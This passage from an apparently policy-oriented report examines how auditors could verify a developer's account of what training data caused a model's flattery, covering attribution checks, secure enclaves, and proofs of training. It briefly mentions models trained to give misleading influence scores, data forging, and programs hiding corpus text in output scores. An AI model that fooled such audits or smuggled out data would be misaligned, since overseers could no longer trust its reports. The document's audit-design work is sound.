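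*Concept Influence* (2026) adds a check in the other direction. It ranked fine-tuning examples by their influence on traits such as sycophancy, then retrained the model once without the most influential examples and once without the least influential. If the ranking is right, the first retrained model should show less of the trait and the second should show more. A developer that had merely found 2,000 unusual examples would struggle to pass both tests.

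One rerun of each version is not enough. In Nautiyal's main experiment, three runs with identical settings produced the trained behaviour on 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts. If flattery varied that much from run to run, and the blamed examples accounted for 20 percentage points, the auditor would need about 18 runs of each version before the difference was twice its standard error. That makes 36 runs to compare two versions, or 54 for all three. This is a lot of work, but each run repeats only one stage, and the protocol would need 10,000 runs for the same claim.

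If the developer does the reruns, one suggestion is that the auditor could borrow the spot-checking idea and secretly choose a few to repeat. If the developer faked 18 of 36 runs, repeating three would include at least one faked run about 89% of the time, and repeating six would do so about 99% of the time. The auditor would still need the stage's data and starting checkpoint to repeat a run.

### Planting examples with known effects

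An auditor can also test the query by adding examples whose effect is known and checking whether they rank highest. Jiao and colleagues ran a similar test on the false facts they had created by swapping names. For each altered name, they removed the ten examples that each method ranked highest, retrained the model, and averaged the results over five runs. The model repeated the false facts less often when they removed the examples picked by attribution methods than when they removed those picked by simpler searches.

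The developer could mix a batch of the auditor's examples into a rerun of the fine-tuning stage. A few of them would teach a harmless nonsense association, and only the auditor would know which. The developer would then run the attribution query on that association. If the planted examples did not rank near the top, the auditor would know that the method, the settings or the developer's software could not be trusted with harder questions. This test is also only a suggestion. Jiao and colleagues planted the examples and ran the attribution themselves, so they had no reason to cheat. A developer that knew which batch came from the auditor could score it honestly and falsify the other scores.

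Nautiyal's results show how a method can pass such a test for the wrong reason. The attribution methods found the training steps that contained the planted behaviour 4 to 5 times as often as chance would. But ranking the steps by gradient size alone did 4.2 to 4.5 times as well as chance, and matched or beat the best attribution method in two runs out of three, because the planted rewards had made those steps' gradients larger. When the comparison covered only the steps in which the planted rewards were active, every method did about as well as chance. An auditor who plants examples should therefore also ask for a ranking by gradient size, and credit the method only for what it finds beyond that.

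Nautiyal also found that the results could change without any retraining. One trained model gave a score of 0.624 on one set of generated answers and 0.526 on another, where guessing would score 0.5. Running the same query on two samples of the model's answers takes little compute and shows whether the result is stable. The study is one researcher's preprint on a small model, but it is among the few direct tests of attribution on reinforcement learning.

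Planted behaviours are easier to trace than flattery. Nautiyal deliberately concentrated the cause in the early steps and a minority of rollouts. Nautiyal also cites other research that found sycophancy spread so widely through a preference dataset that filtering could not remove it without discarding much of the data. A query that finds every planted example may therefore fail to find the causes of flattery. If that research applies to the invented developer's model, the claim that 2,000 examples were mainly responsible for its flattery is probably wrong.

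### Asking for a second method

The auditor can ask the developer to repeat the query with another method, but Schoenegger and Roth's results make the answer hard to interpret. Methods of the same kind share assumptions, so their agreement adds little, while methods of different kinds often disagree even when everyone is honest. For example, a word-overlap method might well miss the preference examples that a gradient method finds, because flattering answers are more alike in manner than in wording. A second method is most useful for narrowing the developer's choice. If the auditor names both methods in advance and requires both rankings, the developer can't quietly drop the less convenient one.

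An auditor can also check whether the scores are consistent with each other, which requires no retraining. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri point out that honest influence scores follow a pattern because they come from a formula, so an auditor who supplies the test inputs can detect invented scores without seeing the training data. For a simple classifier, their test needs a number of queries proportional to the number of input features, which rules it out for a language model with billions of weights.

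A simpler version might still work, because an influence function's score for the average of two behaviours is the average of its scores for each. The auditor could ask for scores on 250 of the flattery prompts, on the other 250, and on all 500 together, in separate requests with different labels. If an example scored 0.4 and 0.2 on the halves but 0.1 on the whole, instead of 0.3, the scores had been changed. This too is a suggestion, and a careful developer could defeat it by multiplying every score by the same factor.

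For instance, a developer could halve every score and still pass, since half of 0.4 and half of 0.2 average to half of 0.3. The removal test has a better chance of exposing this. If the scores of the 2,000 examples add up to a predicted fall of 10 percentage points in flattery, but retraining without them produces a fall of 20, the developer would have to explain the gap. The developer could attribute it to approximation error, and with today's methods the auditor might have to accept that.

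## Could attribution run inside a secure enclave?

If a developer runs an auditor's query on its own machines, it can alter the program or the scores without the auditor noticing. A secure enclave prevents most of this tampering. It is an isolated part of a computer whose memory the processor keeps encrypted, so even the machine's owner can't read the data inside or change the program while it runs.

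Developers and evaluators have been trying out enclaves with language models since 2024. The projects described here ran ordinary evaluations, not attribution. Attribution for one fine-tuning stage looks feasible on the hardware they used, but a whole corpus would be a much bigger job. In either case, the auditor would need some other way to tell whether the developer had loaded the real training data.

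### An enclave session, step by step

Suppose the invented developer lets an auditor use an enclave to check its claim about the 2,000 preference examples. The steps below combine two published procedures. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Google and several evaluation bodies have used, and *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes one that the team built at the University of Cambridge.

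1. Both sides agree on the code. The auditor writes the attribution program using mock data, and the developer supplies the code that runs its model. Each side reads the other's code, builds the software and computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character.
2. One side starts the enclave, on its own machine or a rented one. As the software loads, the processor hashes each layer of it, from the lowest-level system code up to the attribution program.
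3. The processor signs a report of these hashes with a secret key that comes from the chip itself. This is remote attestation. The report also contains a new encryption key that the enclave has just generated, and a random number from whoever requested the report, which proves that the report isn't an old one.
4. Each side checks the signature against the chip manufacturer's certificates and compares the hashes with its own. If anything differs, it sends nothing.
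5. The developer encrypts its weights and preference data so that only this enclave can read them. The auditor does the same with the flattery prompts and grading instructions.
6. When both sides have approved the run, the program starts. Only the agreed outputs leave, and the enclave signs them together with the hashes of the weights, the data and the program.
7. The enclave shuts down, and the processor destroys the key to its memory.

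Comparing hashes is useful only if building the software from the same source code always produces an identical file. Otherwise the auditor knows the enclave is running some fixed program, but not which one.

Whoever starts the enclave can switch it off, so a developer acting as host could end a session it disliked. In the Cambridge design, the enclave publishes its first attestation before anyone loads a model. If that record goes to a permanent public log, the log will show that the session started even if it was abandoned.

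### What people have built

In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe a 2024 trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions. The session took 28 minutes with everyone on one call. Transferring the files and running the test took just over a minute, and the participants spent the rest agreeing on and approving the code. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the trial did not protect anyone's real secrets.

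Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, which has about eight billion weights, on three standard benchmarks with 500 prompts each. Their enclaves ran on ordinary processors without a GPU (the type of chip that usually runs AI models) and had little memory, so the researchers compressed each weight to four bits. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 for a less compressed version on a GPU, and each token cost about 48 times as much. Most of the extra cost came from the missing GPU, since the enclave only doubled the cost compared with the same kind of processor without an enclave. The paper instead reports 21.7 times the cost of a GPU, which matches its prices for the processors without an enclave.

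In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the first trial with real secrets on both sides. AVERI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested a proprietary Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, using unpublished safety prompts. They never saw the weights, and Google never saw the prompts or the model's answers. The model ran on a single Nvidia H100 GPU, whose 80 gigabytes of memory can hold at most 40 billion weights at two bytes each. The project's report cites an Nvidia estimate that enclaves slow the work by less than 5%, but gives no measurement of its own.

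The evaluators still had to trust Google at several points. Rewriting the model's code to use only open-source components would have taken too long, so AVERI accepted that some of the code went into the enclave without anyone outside Google inspecting it. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. The enclave's operating system was open source, but outsiders could not build an identical copy without private signing keys.

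A project by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, comes closest to what attribution needs. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argued in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that evaluators must examine a model's internals as well as its answers. The think tank's 2026 design lets an evaluator record and alter the numbers a model computes as it processes text, and calculate how changes to the input would affect the output, while the software limits and monitors what leaves the enclave.

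McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report the test results in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, written on behalf of Tinfoil, whose enclave platform Pour Demain used. The test ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, on eight H200 GPUs. The enclave made the model 6.7% slower in ordinary use and 33.4% slower with the software for recording internal numbers attached.

The GPU runs at almost full speed in an enclave, and the delay comes from encrypting its traffic to and from the main processor. Normally the software records the operations that produce one token and replays them with a single instruction. The tool that records the model's internals can't read them during a replay, so the main processor has to send hundreds of separate instructions over the encrypted link for each token. McCann-Sayles and Verma think better software could avoid some of this delay.

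| Project | Model | Hardware | What ran | Slowdown or cost of the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, Anthropic and UK institute, 2024 | GPT-2 | H100 GPU | Five rows of biology data | Not measured |
| *Attestable Audits*, 2025 | Llama-3.1-8B, compressed | Processors without a GPU | Three public benchmarks | 2.2 times the cost of the same number of processor cores without an enclave |
| Pour Demain, 2026 | GLM-5.1, about 744 billion weights | Eight H200 GPUs | Text generation, with and without recording of internals | 6.7% without recording, 33.4% with it |
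| Google, AVERI and Singapore institute, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | One H100 GPU | Unpublished safety prompts | Not measured; cites under 5% |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) judged that confidential evaluations needed to become significantly more efficient before they would be practical for the most advanced models. Pour Demain's figures suggest that speed is no longer the main difficulty for tests of a finished model. OpenMined goes further, arguing that the obstacle to deep audits is now institutional design, not physics or economics. That may be right for evaluations, but it is too early to say for attribution because none of these projects has measured the overhead attribution adds.

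### What attribution would add

Most attribution methods need gradients with respect to the model's weights, but Pour Demain's design offers only the gradient with respect to the input, which is far smaller. If a model represents each token with 4,096 numbers, a 1,000-token prompt has an input gradient of about 4 million numbers. If the model has 100 billion weights, its weight gradient has 100 billion numbers, and the program has to compute a separate gradient for every training example.

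Moving each full gradient off the GPU would send 0.4 terabytes per example over the slow encrypted link. Shrinking each gradient to 4,096 numbers on the GPU first, as TRAK does, would reduce that to 16 kilobytes. Pour Demain's 33.4% might then overstate the overhead, because it comes from generating text one token at a time, where each instruction does little work, whereas a gradient calculation handles a whole text at once.

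A developer might want to hide parts of its model code from an attribution auditor, as Anthropic keeps its architecture from METR. *Double Blind Evals* proposes that the owner black out the secret parts and that software check that the blacked-out code uses only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

A secure enclave can protect the auditor's prompts but does not guarantee correct gradients. Machine-learning libraries include a standard function that passes numbers through unchanged but blocks the gradient. If hidden code used this function in some layers, the model would give the same answers, but the attribution scores would ignore those layers. An auditor could keep the function off the list of approved operations. The agreed program could also change the weights slightly and check that the loss changes by as much as the gradient predicts, which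 would expose a blocked layer without revealing how the model works.

Unlike these evaluations, attribution also needs the training data. The program can process all the data for every query, or process it once and store a compressed gradient for each example. At 16 kilobytes per gradient, this index would take up about 6.5 gigabytes for 400,000 preference pairs and about 16 terabytes for a billion training examples. Later queries could use the index and would run quickly.

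If the developer built the index outside the enclave, it could tamper with the entries, and the enclave would then run the correct calculation on false data. Schnabl and colleagues faced a similar problem with model compression. In their design, an enclave compresses the model and signs the hashes of both versions, so outsiders can verify that one came from the other. An enclave could build an index in the same way and sign the hashes of the data, weights, program and index. The developer could then store the index, because any later change would alter its hash.

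An index of a whole pretraining corpus would need far more machines. Building it would take roughly as much computing as pretraining, which also computes a gradient for each example about once. Only the developer is likely to have enough machines, and every one would have to run as an enclave and pass attestation. Anthropic has noted that not all AI chips fully support this kind of protection yet.

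Linking many machines also creates new ways for information to leak. The organisers of the 2024 trial warned that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal proprietary information about a model, even if the messages are encrypted. *Double Blind Evals* names encrypted clusters of many machines as the next milestone, and Pour Demain has so far reached eight GPUs.

### What may leave the enclave

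Schnabl and colleagues' program released only one overall result per audit. An attribution auditor would need more than a single number to identify which data caused a behaviour, but each additional output can reveal some of the training corpus.

A dishonest program could hide text from the corpus in the scores it outputs. If the auditor receives 1,000 scores of four bytes each, the program could use those 4,000 bytes to encode about 650 words. If the output rule rounds every score to one of 100 levels, the limit falls to about 830 bytes, or some 140 words. The developer would notice the hidden text scheme if it could read the whole program, so rounding matters most when the auditor has hidden part of the code. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a similar safeguard for a model's internals, a controlled exit that limits how much an evaluator could extract.

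Honest scores can leak too, which is why group totals need added noise. But a developer that adds the noise itself could choose a convenient number and call it random. The program in the enclave can draw the noise instead, so that neither side chooses it or sees the exact total. The right amount of noise depends on how many questions the auditor has asked, and an enclave that starts blank each time can't count those from earlier sessions. The simplest solution is to put all the queries into one session. For the flattering model, the two sides might agree to release:

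- the total score of the 2,000 blamed examples and of each dataset, with noise
- the number of the 200 highest-scoring examples that came from each dataset
- the record numbers of those 200 examples, without their text

The auditor could then ask to read those 200 records on a screen in the developer's office, with names masked. The developer would learn from the list roughly what the auditor was looking for, but by then the scores would be final. The developer could still refuse to show a record, but the auditor would know its number and could report the refusal, a safeguard that EleutherAI's trial lacked.

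This arrangement might also get around one of the limits on METR's access to Anthropic. METR is not allowed to see customer data, but a program in an enclave could score customers' conversations without anyone at METR reading them. Anthropic would still have to agree, and privacy law would still apply.

### Checking the flattery claim

Preference data is a good place to start because there is so little of it. If the developer trained on 400,000 pairs of 10 kilobytes each, the whole dataset is four gigabytes. Xiao and Aranguri spent $320 to rank a similar number of pairs with the gradient method LESS. Adding Pour Demain's 33.4% would bring that to about $430. They used a small open model, and the cost for a commercial model would be higher, very roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

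The auditor could also rerun preference training inside the enclave, with and without the 2,000 examples. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the preparation stage of their design could include fine-tuning, but they have not built this. The agreed program would choose the random seeds and the 2,000 examples for the control run. The enclave would sign each result along with hashes of the input data, so the auditor would not need to repeat a secret selection of runs to catch faked results.

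The enclave would also keep the 500 flattery prompts secret from the developer, even while the program generated and graded the model's answers. The grading model would therefore also need to run inside the enclave, where it would take up some of the memory.

Supervised fine-tuning data should come next, since Yang and colleagues found the most flattering datasets there. If that data were 7 to 43 times as large as the preference data, as in their models, scoring it at the same price per example would cost between $3,000 and $18,000 for a small model. That is still affordable, and it would test whether anything else contributed as much as the preference data, which scoring the preference data alone can't settle. To check whether the model already flattered people after pretraining, the auditor could load the checkpoint from before fine-tuning into the same enclave and run the prompts on it,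 without scoring any of the pretraining text.

### What the signature proves

Suppose the signed result attributes 40% of the total score to the blamed examples and 35% to a fine-tuning dataset that the developer never mentioned. The signature shows that the agreed program produced those figures from inputs with the stated hashes, so the developer couldn't have altered the scores afterwards, used a different method or changed the settings.

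If the developer had left out the second dataset, however, the enclave would still have hashed the smaller collection and signed the result. To rule this out, the developer would have to commit to the real corpus beforehand, for instance by publishing a hash of it at the time of training.

The auditor also needs evidence that the audited model is the one customers use. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each model version an arbitrary identifier, which would let evaluators check this without learning anything else about the model. A hash of the weights would work as the identifier. In the last stage of Schnabl and colleagues' design, customers' conversations also run in an enclave, which checks that the weights match the audited hash before it answers. If a developer runs the customer model on ordinary servers instead, the auditor has no hash from those servers to compare with the audited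 one.

An enclave doesn't improve the attribution method either. If EK-FAC gives poor estimates for a particular model, the auditor will get poor estimates with a valid signature. An enclave also wouldn't reveal that a developer had trained its model to give misleading influence scores, as Yadav and colleagues did with small classifiers.

### Who the auditor still has to trust

The auditor has to trust the company that made the chip. The company's certificates are the only evidence that a signature came from a genuine enclave, so anyone who obtained its signing keys could make a fake enclave appear genuine. The lowest layers of software on the chip are also secret, and nobody outside the company can rebuild them. *Double Blind Evals* describes it as partly reassuring that this software is the same for every customer, which makes it hard to target one victim.

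The report also argues that an attack would require the chip maker and the owner of the machine to work together. This gives less assurance if the developer under audit owns the machine, because the auditor is then relying on the chip maker alone. An auditor should ask for a machine owned by a company unconnected to the developer, and for an attestation service that the developer doesn't run.

Researchers have found physical weaknesses in enclave hardware, so it matters who hosts the machine. If the developer hosts it, the auditor's prompts and the accuracy of the scores are most at risk. If the auditor hosts it, the weights and training data are. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, concluded in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology is not sufficient on its own to secure a whole system, and advised users to take the remaining risks into account.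 An attribution session puts the weights and training data in the same place, so the developer risks exposing more than it would in an ordinary evaluation.

Schnabl and colleagues point out that the parties could run the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, and each could rely on whichever it trusted. Anyone faking a result would then have to fake it on every enclave. But each extra enclave would hold another copy of the secrets, and a flaw in any one could expose them. Because the auditor would get most of the benefit and the developer would bear most of the risk, the two are more likely to settle on a single machine in the data centre of a company that neither controls.

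## How can a developer show that the corpus and checkpoints supplied are the real ones?

An enclave's signature covers only the files the developer loaded. In the flattery audit, with all the data included, the blamed preference examples had 40% of the total score and the unmentioned fine-tuning dataset had 35%. If the developer leaves that dataset out, the blamed examples' share rises to 40/65, or 62%, and the audit appears to confirm the claim.

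A developer could also supply checkpoints from a different training run, by mistake or on purpose, and the attribution scores would then describe that run. Comparing hashes can show that the last checkpoint is the model on sale, but the auditor still needs evidence that the developer trained it on the corpus supplied and on nothing else. Usually only the developer has records that could show this.

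### Commitments made during training

A cryptographic commitment is a short value that the developer publishes, or gives to a third party, to fix the contents of some data without revealing them. For a corpus, the usual method is a Merkle tree. The developer hashes every example, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats until a single hash, the root, remains. Changing even one character changes the root. To prove later that an example is in the tree, the developer reveals the example and one hash from each level, which for a billion examples is about 30 hashes, or less than a kilobyte. An outsider could guess a short record, such as a phone number, and check the guess against its hash, so the developer should add a secret random number to each example before hashing it.

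*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), a proposal for paying data suppliers, extends this to the whole training run. The developer commits to the list of documents and to the random starting weights. After each step, or at chosen checkpoints, it adds a ledger entry with the documents used, the model's test results and a commitment to the new weights. A chain of hashes links the entries, so nobody can change an old one without detection. The paper warns that such a ledger doesn't verify that the training happened as recorded; a developer could write false entries from the first day.

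A hash shows only that the files have not changed since the hash was recorded, so its date matters. If the developer computes it when the auditor arrives, it could already have removed a dataset that caused a fault, such as a tendency to flatter people. If it gave the hash to a third party during training, it would have had to remove the dataset before anyone knew about the fault. Early commitments therefore work well against a developer that wants to shift the blame after a fault appears, but they do little against one that knew from the start that it had something to hide, such as pirated books.

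A developer could also register hashes of two versions of the corpus, one with the fine-tuning dataset and one without, and later reveal whichever version suits it. The third party should therefore keep every hash it receives, and the auditor should ask the developer to explain each one. The hashes should also cover the other records that attribution methods need, including the unfiltered data, batch order, checkpoints and reward records.

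### Proof-of-training-data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes proof-of-training-data, a way to test whether a developer's records match its model. The developer gives the auditor a transcript containing the data in training order, the code and settings, and a checkpoint from the end of each segment of training. The auditor runs tests that need little computing power on every segment and repeats the training for only a few. A government that instead repeated the entire run for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers combined.

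Before training, the developer has to hash its dataset and combine the hash with a random number of its choice to make the seed that sets the starting weights and the order of the data. This commits the developer to that dataset. If the developer later declares a corpus with even one character changed, the seed changes and gives a completely different order, which won't match the checkpoints.

To test whether the corpus matches the checkpoints, the auditor can use a model's brief memorisation of what it has just seen. Right after a model trains on a text, its loss on that text falls by more than its loss on other text, and the difference then fades. The auditor samples about 1% of each segment and measures how much the loss on each example fell between the checkpoints before and after that segment. If the declared order is false, the loss should have fallen by more than it did for the typical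 example in the corpus on about half of the sampled examples. If it did so on 65 out of 100, the probability of that happening by chance would be less than 1 in 500.

The auditor can use the same measurements to check whether the developer skipped data that it claims to have used. The auditor first finds the level of improvement that 10% of text held out of training falls below. Suppose that only 1% of examples fall below that level in a segment the developer used in full. If the developer skipped half of the segment, about 10% of the skipped half would fall below the level, as with held-out text, and the share for the whole segment would rise to 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%. Dividing by 10% gives 55%, a rough upper limit on the fraction skipped. In experiments with GPT-2, this estimate separated segments used in full from ones in which the developer had skipped as little as 5%.

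This would help to confirm that the developer had used its preference data, but it wouldn't reveal undeclared training data, because the auditor can't test for memorisation of a text that they don't have. Choi and colleagues instead look at how far the weights moved in each segment. When they secretly added 50% more data to one segment as web text, or 5% more as computer code, the weights moved noticeably further than in neighbouring segments. A developer could conceal this by skipping an equal amount of declared data, but the test for skipped data would then catch it. If the developer spread the extra data across the whole run, no segment would stand out, so the auditor should also rerun a few randomly chosen segments.

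#### What the auditor has to repeat

The tests cost about 1.3% as much computing as the original training. Each repeated segment adds to that. In the GPT-2 experiment, which had 18 segments, one segment was 5.6% of the run. For a hypothetical $50 million run with 1,000 segments, the tests would cost about $650,000 and each repeated segment $50,000. Shorter segments make repeating cheaper but require more storage. At 1.2 terabytes for each complete checkpoint of a 100-billion-weight model, 1,000 checkpoints take up 1.2 petabytes. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying the integrity of training, limits the storage by committing to all of an epoch's checkpoints with a single Merkle root and keeping only the segments drawn for checking. (An epoch is one pass through the data.)

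*SciCheck* also explains why repeating a few segments isn't enough. In proof-of-learning, an older scheme, the developer logs its checkpoints and data, and a verifier repeats part of the log. Later researchers found that a dishonest developer could fabricate a log that passed, using less computation than honest training. One way is to join the start of one run to the end of another. Choi and colleagues simulated this and found that the weights jumped at the join and that the later checkpoints showed no memorisation of the earlier segments. A dishonest developer can also average two real checkpoints to fabricate the ones in between. This kept the loss curve smooth, but the fabricated checkpoints did not show the usual memorisation.

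#### What the tests miss

Choi and colleagues present the tests as a first proposal that others may find ways to defeat. They acknowledge that the tests don't detect small additions of data, and so can't yet find a copyright violation or a backdoor. A developer might also hide extra training by using a lower learning rate than it reported. If 2,000 undeclared examples were spread evenly through a stage with 400,000, they would add 0.5% to each segment, a tenth of the proportion of computer code in the experiment. A large hidden dataset, such as the one that accounts for 35% of the score in the flattery case, would be easier to find.

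The evidence also comes from small models. Choi and colleagues simulated the cheating on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights and looked for memorisation in models with up to a billion. The memorisation pattern was clearer in larger models, which is encouraging, but weaker towards the end of training, when the learning rate is low. Fine-tuning comes after that and often uses low learning rates too, so the tests may work less well on the stage that matters most for flattery.

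The method has a bigger gap for reinforcement learning. The seed depends on the whole dataset, which doesn't exist until the run is over, so the developer can't hash it beforehand. The method therefore couldn't confirm a developer's account of a reward signal like GPT-4o's thumbs-up clicks.

Choi and colleagues also assume that the developer trusts the auditor with its training data, weights and code, so the objections to sending files to outsiders still apply. They suggest that a developer might hand over only hashes and supply the files on a secure cluster during the check, but they leave the design of such a system to others.

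### Different data, nearly the same weights

An auditor who has only the finished weights can't work out which corpus produced them, because different corpora can produce the same model. For example, the single-weight model in the methods section was trained on 1, 2 and 6, and its weight settled at the mean, 3. A corpus of 2 and 4 gives the same gradient at every step and the same final weight, so an auditor who repeated the training on 2 and 4 would reproduce every checkpoint. The auditor would then have no record of the 6, which had the largest influence of any example.

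In larger models, data forging means replacing a real batch with a different one that produces nearly the same gradient, then blaming the small difference on hardware. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard method, in which the forger draws many random batches from the data it is willing to declare and picks the one whose update comes closest to the recorded checkpoint. Thudi and colleagues had earlier proved that this can succeed to any precision if the batches are large enough and the forger can draw freely from the source of the data, but in practice nobody has unlimited batches.

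A developer could use forging to claim falsely that it had removed the 2,000 preference examples. Without retraining anything, it would forge every batch that contained one of them and present the new record as proof that its model had never trained on them. The examples would still influence the model, and a membership test might flag them, but the developer could answer with a training record that seems to reproduce the model. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a framework for proving that a developer has deleted data from a model, defines the attack this way and notes that a forged batch can differ in size from the original.

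An auditor who repeats the training steps can catch today's forgeries by setting the error tolerance at the level of ordinary hardware noise. Honest runs differ slightly because chips round their sums and may add numbers in a different order. Suliman and colleagues measured these differences on several kinds of network, including transformers trained on text, and found that the errors in existing forgeries were often several orders of magnitude larger. They also found that in simple networks, infinitely many fake batches can match a gradient exactly, but finding one made of valid data, such as images with legal pixel values, is hard. They conjecture that it may be infeasible but have not proved it, and they call for more work on better attacks.

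The defence requires the intermediate checkpoints and the batches, so a developer's statement about its corpus deserves little weight if the only evidence is that the final weights are consistent with it. The auditor can be stricter when there is less hardware noise. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Verde, which uses a software library that fixes the order of arithmetic so that different chips give identical results. Verde can also settle disputes with little computation when two parties have both run the training. Each party commits to its state after every step. A referee compares the middle states, then the middle of whichever half contains the disagreement, and so on until it finds the first step on which the parties differ. This takes 13 comparisons for a fine-tuning stage of 6,250 steps, and the referee repeats only the part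 in dispute.

### A signed record of every step

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) tries to make it hard for a developer to avoid keeping a truthful record of training, instead of testing the record afterwards. Software running alongside the training program writes a signed entry for every update, each linked to the one before. An entry contains fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer state and the batch, before and after the update. The software then replays a random selection of updates to check that the recorded data produces the recorded change.

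The fingerprint of the weights has to be quick to compute, so each weight matrix is multiplied by a fixed set of vectors and the much smaller result is hashed. Liu and Sharma prove that any change to the weights that preserves the fingerprint must alter more than a few of them, which makes the change easier to detect with a replay.

Like the spot-checks of retrained models, random replays are most likely to miss small deceptions. If the software replays 1% of updates at random and undeclared data affected 500 updates, the chance that the replays miss them all is under 1%. If it affected only 20, the chance is 82%. A developer trying to hide a small, potent batch of examples would probably succeed with only 1% of updates replayed, so the auditor would have to insist on far more replays for the fine-tuning stages, where they take less compute.

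Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. On the largest, it made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory. The same slowdown would add nearly $10 million to a $50 million run, which few developers would accept voluntarily. For a single fine-tuning stage, the extra cost would be small. The system might also suit reinforcement learning, because it records each batch as it arrives and doesn't need a dataset fixed in advance. The record would show that certain rollouts produced a given update, but not that the model had written them in response to the stated prompts.

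A verifier can use the record to check whether the model trained on a particular text. Ruling out a text is harder, and Liu and Sharma's method fully protects against a developer that falsely claims to have withheld something only if the verifier also has the training data. In the practical version, the signing software runs on the developer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that nobody can copy or alter it because they have obfuscated its code. That assumption is reasonable for a public leaderboard of research models, which is one of their aims. A large company with a strong motive and skilled engineers would be harder to defend against, and an auditor would be safer with a signing key held in hardware.

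### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the developer's software or to show anyone the data. In 2024, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, built a system of this kind, called ZKAudit. It works in two stages:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to every training example. A public source of randomness sets the order of the data, and the developer trains the model, starting from random weights or from a public model. For each batch it produces a proof that it computed the predictions, the gradients and the new weights correctly. It then publishes the proofs and a commitment to the final weights.
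2. An auditor names any calculation on the data and weights. The developer runs it privately and returns the answer with a proof that it used the same committed data and weights.

If ZKAudit's proofs are valid, the developer cannot have trained on anything outside the committed corpus after the starting point. The second stage could in principle include calculating an attribution score. However, ZKAudit reveals the model's architecture, which Anthropic won't show even to METR. It also doesn't stop a developer from poisoning its own data, and it can't show whether a dataset's description is true.

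The main obstacle is the computing time needed to make the proofs. For MobileNet v2, a compact image classifier, proving one training step on a single picture took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision. Checking the proof took about a hundredth of a second. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues ran full training and estimated the cost of proving it, without producing all the proofs. On three image tasks, the models came within 0.7 percentage points of ordinary training, despite the less precise arithmetic that the proofs require.

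Their closest equivalent to attribution is a counterfactual audit, in which the developer trains a model twice, with some change to the inputs or settings, and proves both runs. They put the cost at $8,456 for a small recommender system trained on 900,188 film ratings. Their comparison with the $13 million that a large American company pays on average for a financial audit is not very informative, because no such company would rely on a recommender that small.

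#### Proofs for fine-tuning

More recent systems reduce the work by proving only a light form of fine-tuning. In LoRA, a common technique, the developer freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices, so there are far fewer updates to prove. *VeriLoRA* (2025) describes itself as the first zero-knowledge proof system for this kind of training.

In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025), the developer publishes hashes of the dataset, the starting model and the training rules before training, and a notary can record them. The paper reports that each training step takes 16.8 seconds to prove with the smaller of two sizes of added matrix and 31.2 seconds with the larger. A laptop can check the final proof, about four megabytes, in under a fifth of a second. The proof failed when the researchers deliberately altered the learning rate.

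At those speeds, one pass through 400,000 preference pairs in batches of 64 would take 6,250 steps, or between 29 and 54 hours of proving, and probably more because each pair has two answers. That is feasible, but the results need independent confirmation because some of the figures are inconsistent. One epoch on the main dataset of 200,000 pairs, in the stated batches of 64, would take 3,125 steps, but the paper reports its per-epoch results for 10,000 steps.

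A proof of this kind also covers only the stage that the developer proves. It treats the original model as a fixed file with a known hash and doesn't verify the data used to train it, so it would miss any flattery the model learned earlier. The method also still takes too much computation to be practical when fine-tuning updates all the weights.

#### The distance to frontier pretraining

Allen and colleagues judge that verifiable training lags far behind what state-of-the-art models would need. Liu and Sharma cite a system that proves an update to a model with 10 million weights in just under a second. As a rough estimate, if the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, proving one update to a model with 100 billion would take almost three hours, and proving a run of 100,000 updates would take about 30 years. The real time would be longer, because each update in pretraining uses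 far more data than the updates in that test. Using more machines would shorten the time but not reduce the total computation.

| Route | Who or what the auditor has to trust | What stays secret | Largest demonstration | Undeclared data it catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated hash of the corpus | The developer, to have hashed everything, and whoever holds the hash | The corpus | Works at any size | None, only changes made after the date |
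| Proof-of-training-data | Statistical tests without a formal guarantee | Nothing is secret from the auditor | 124 million weights for cheating tests, 1 billion for memorisation | Large or unusual additions |
| Signed record of every step | Obfuscated software on the developer's machines | Training method; data too, unless the auditor must rule a text out | 2 billion weights | Any, but small additions often escape the replays |
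| ZKAudit | Standard cryptography | Data and weights, but not architecture | Small image classifier and recommender | Any added after the starting model |
| Proofs of LoRA fine-tuning | Standard cryptography | Training examples | Small matrices added to a frozen language model | Any added during that stage |

### Evidence from other people's records

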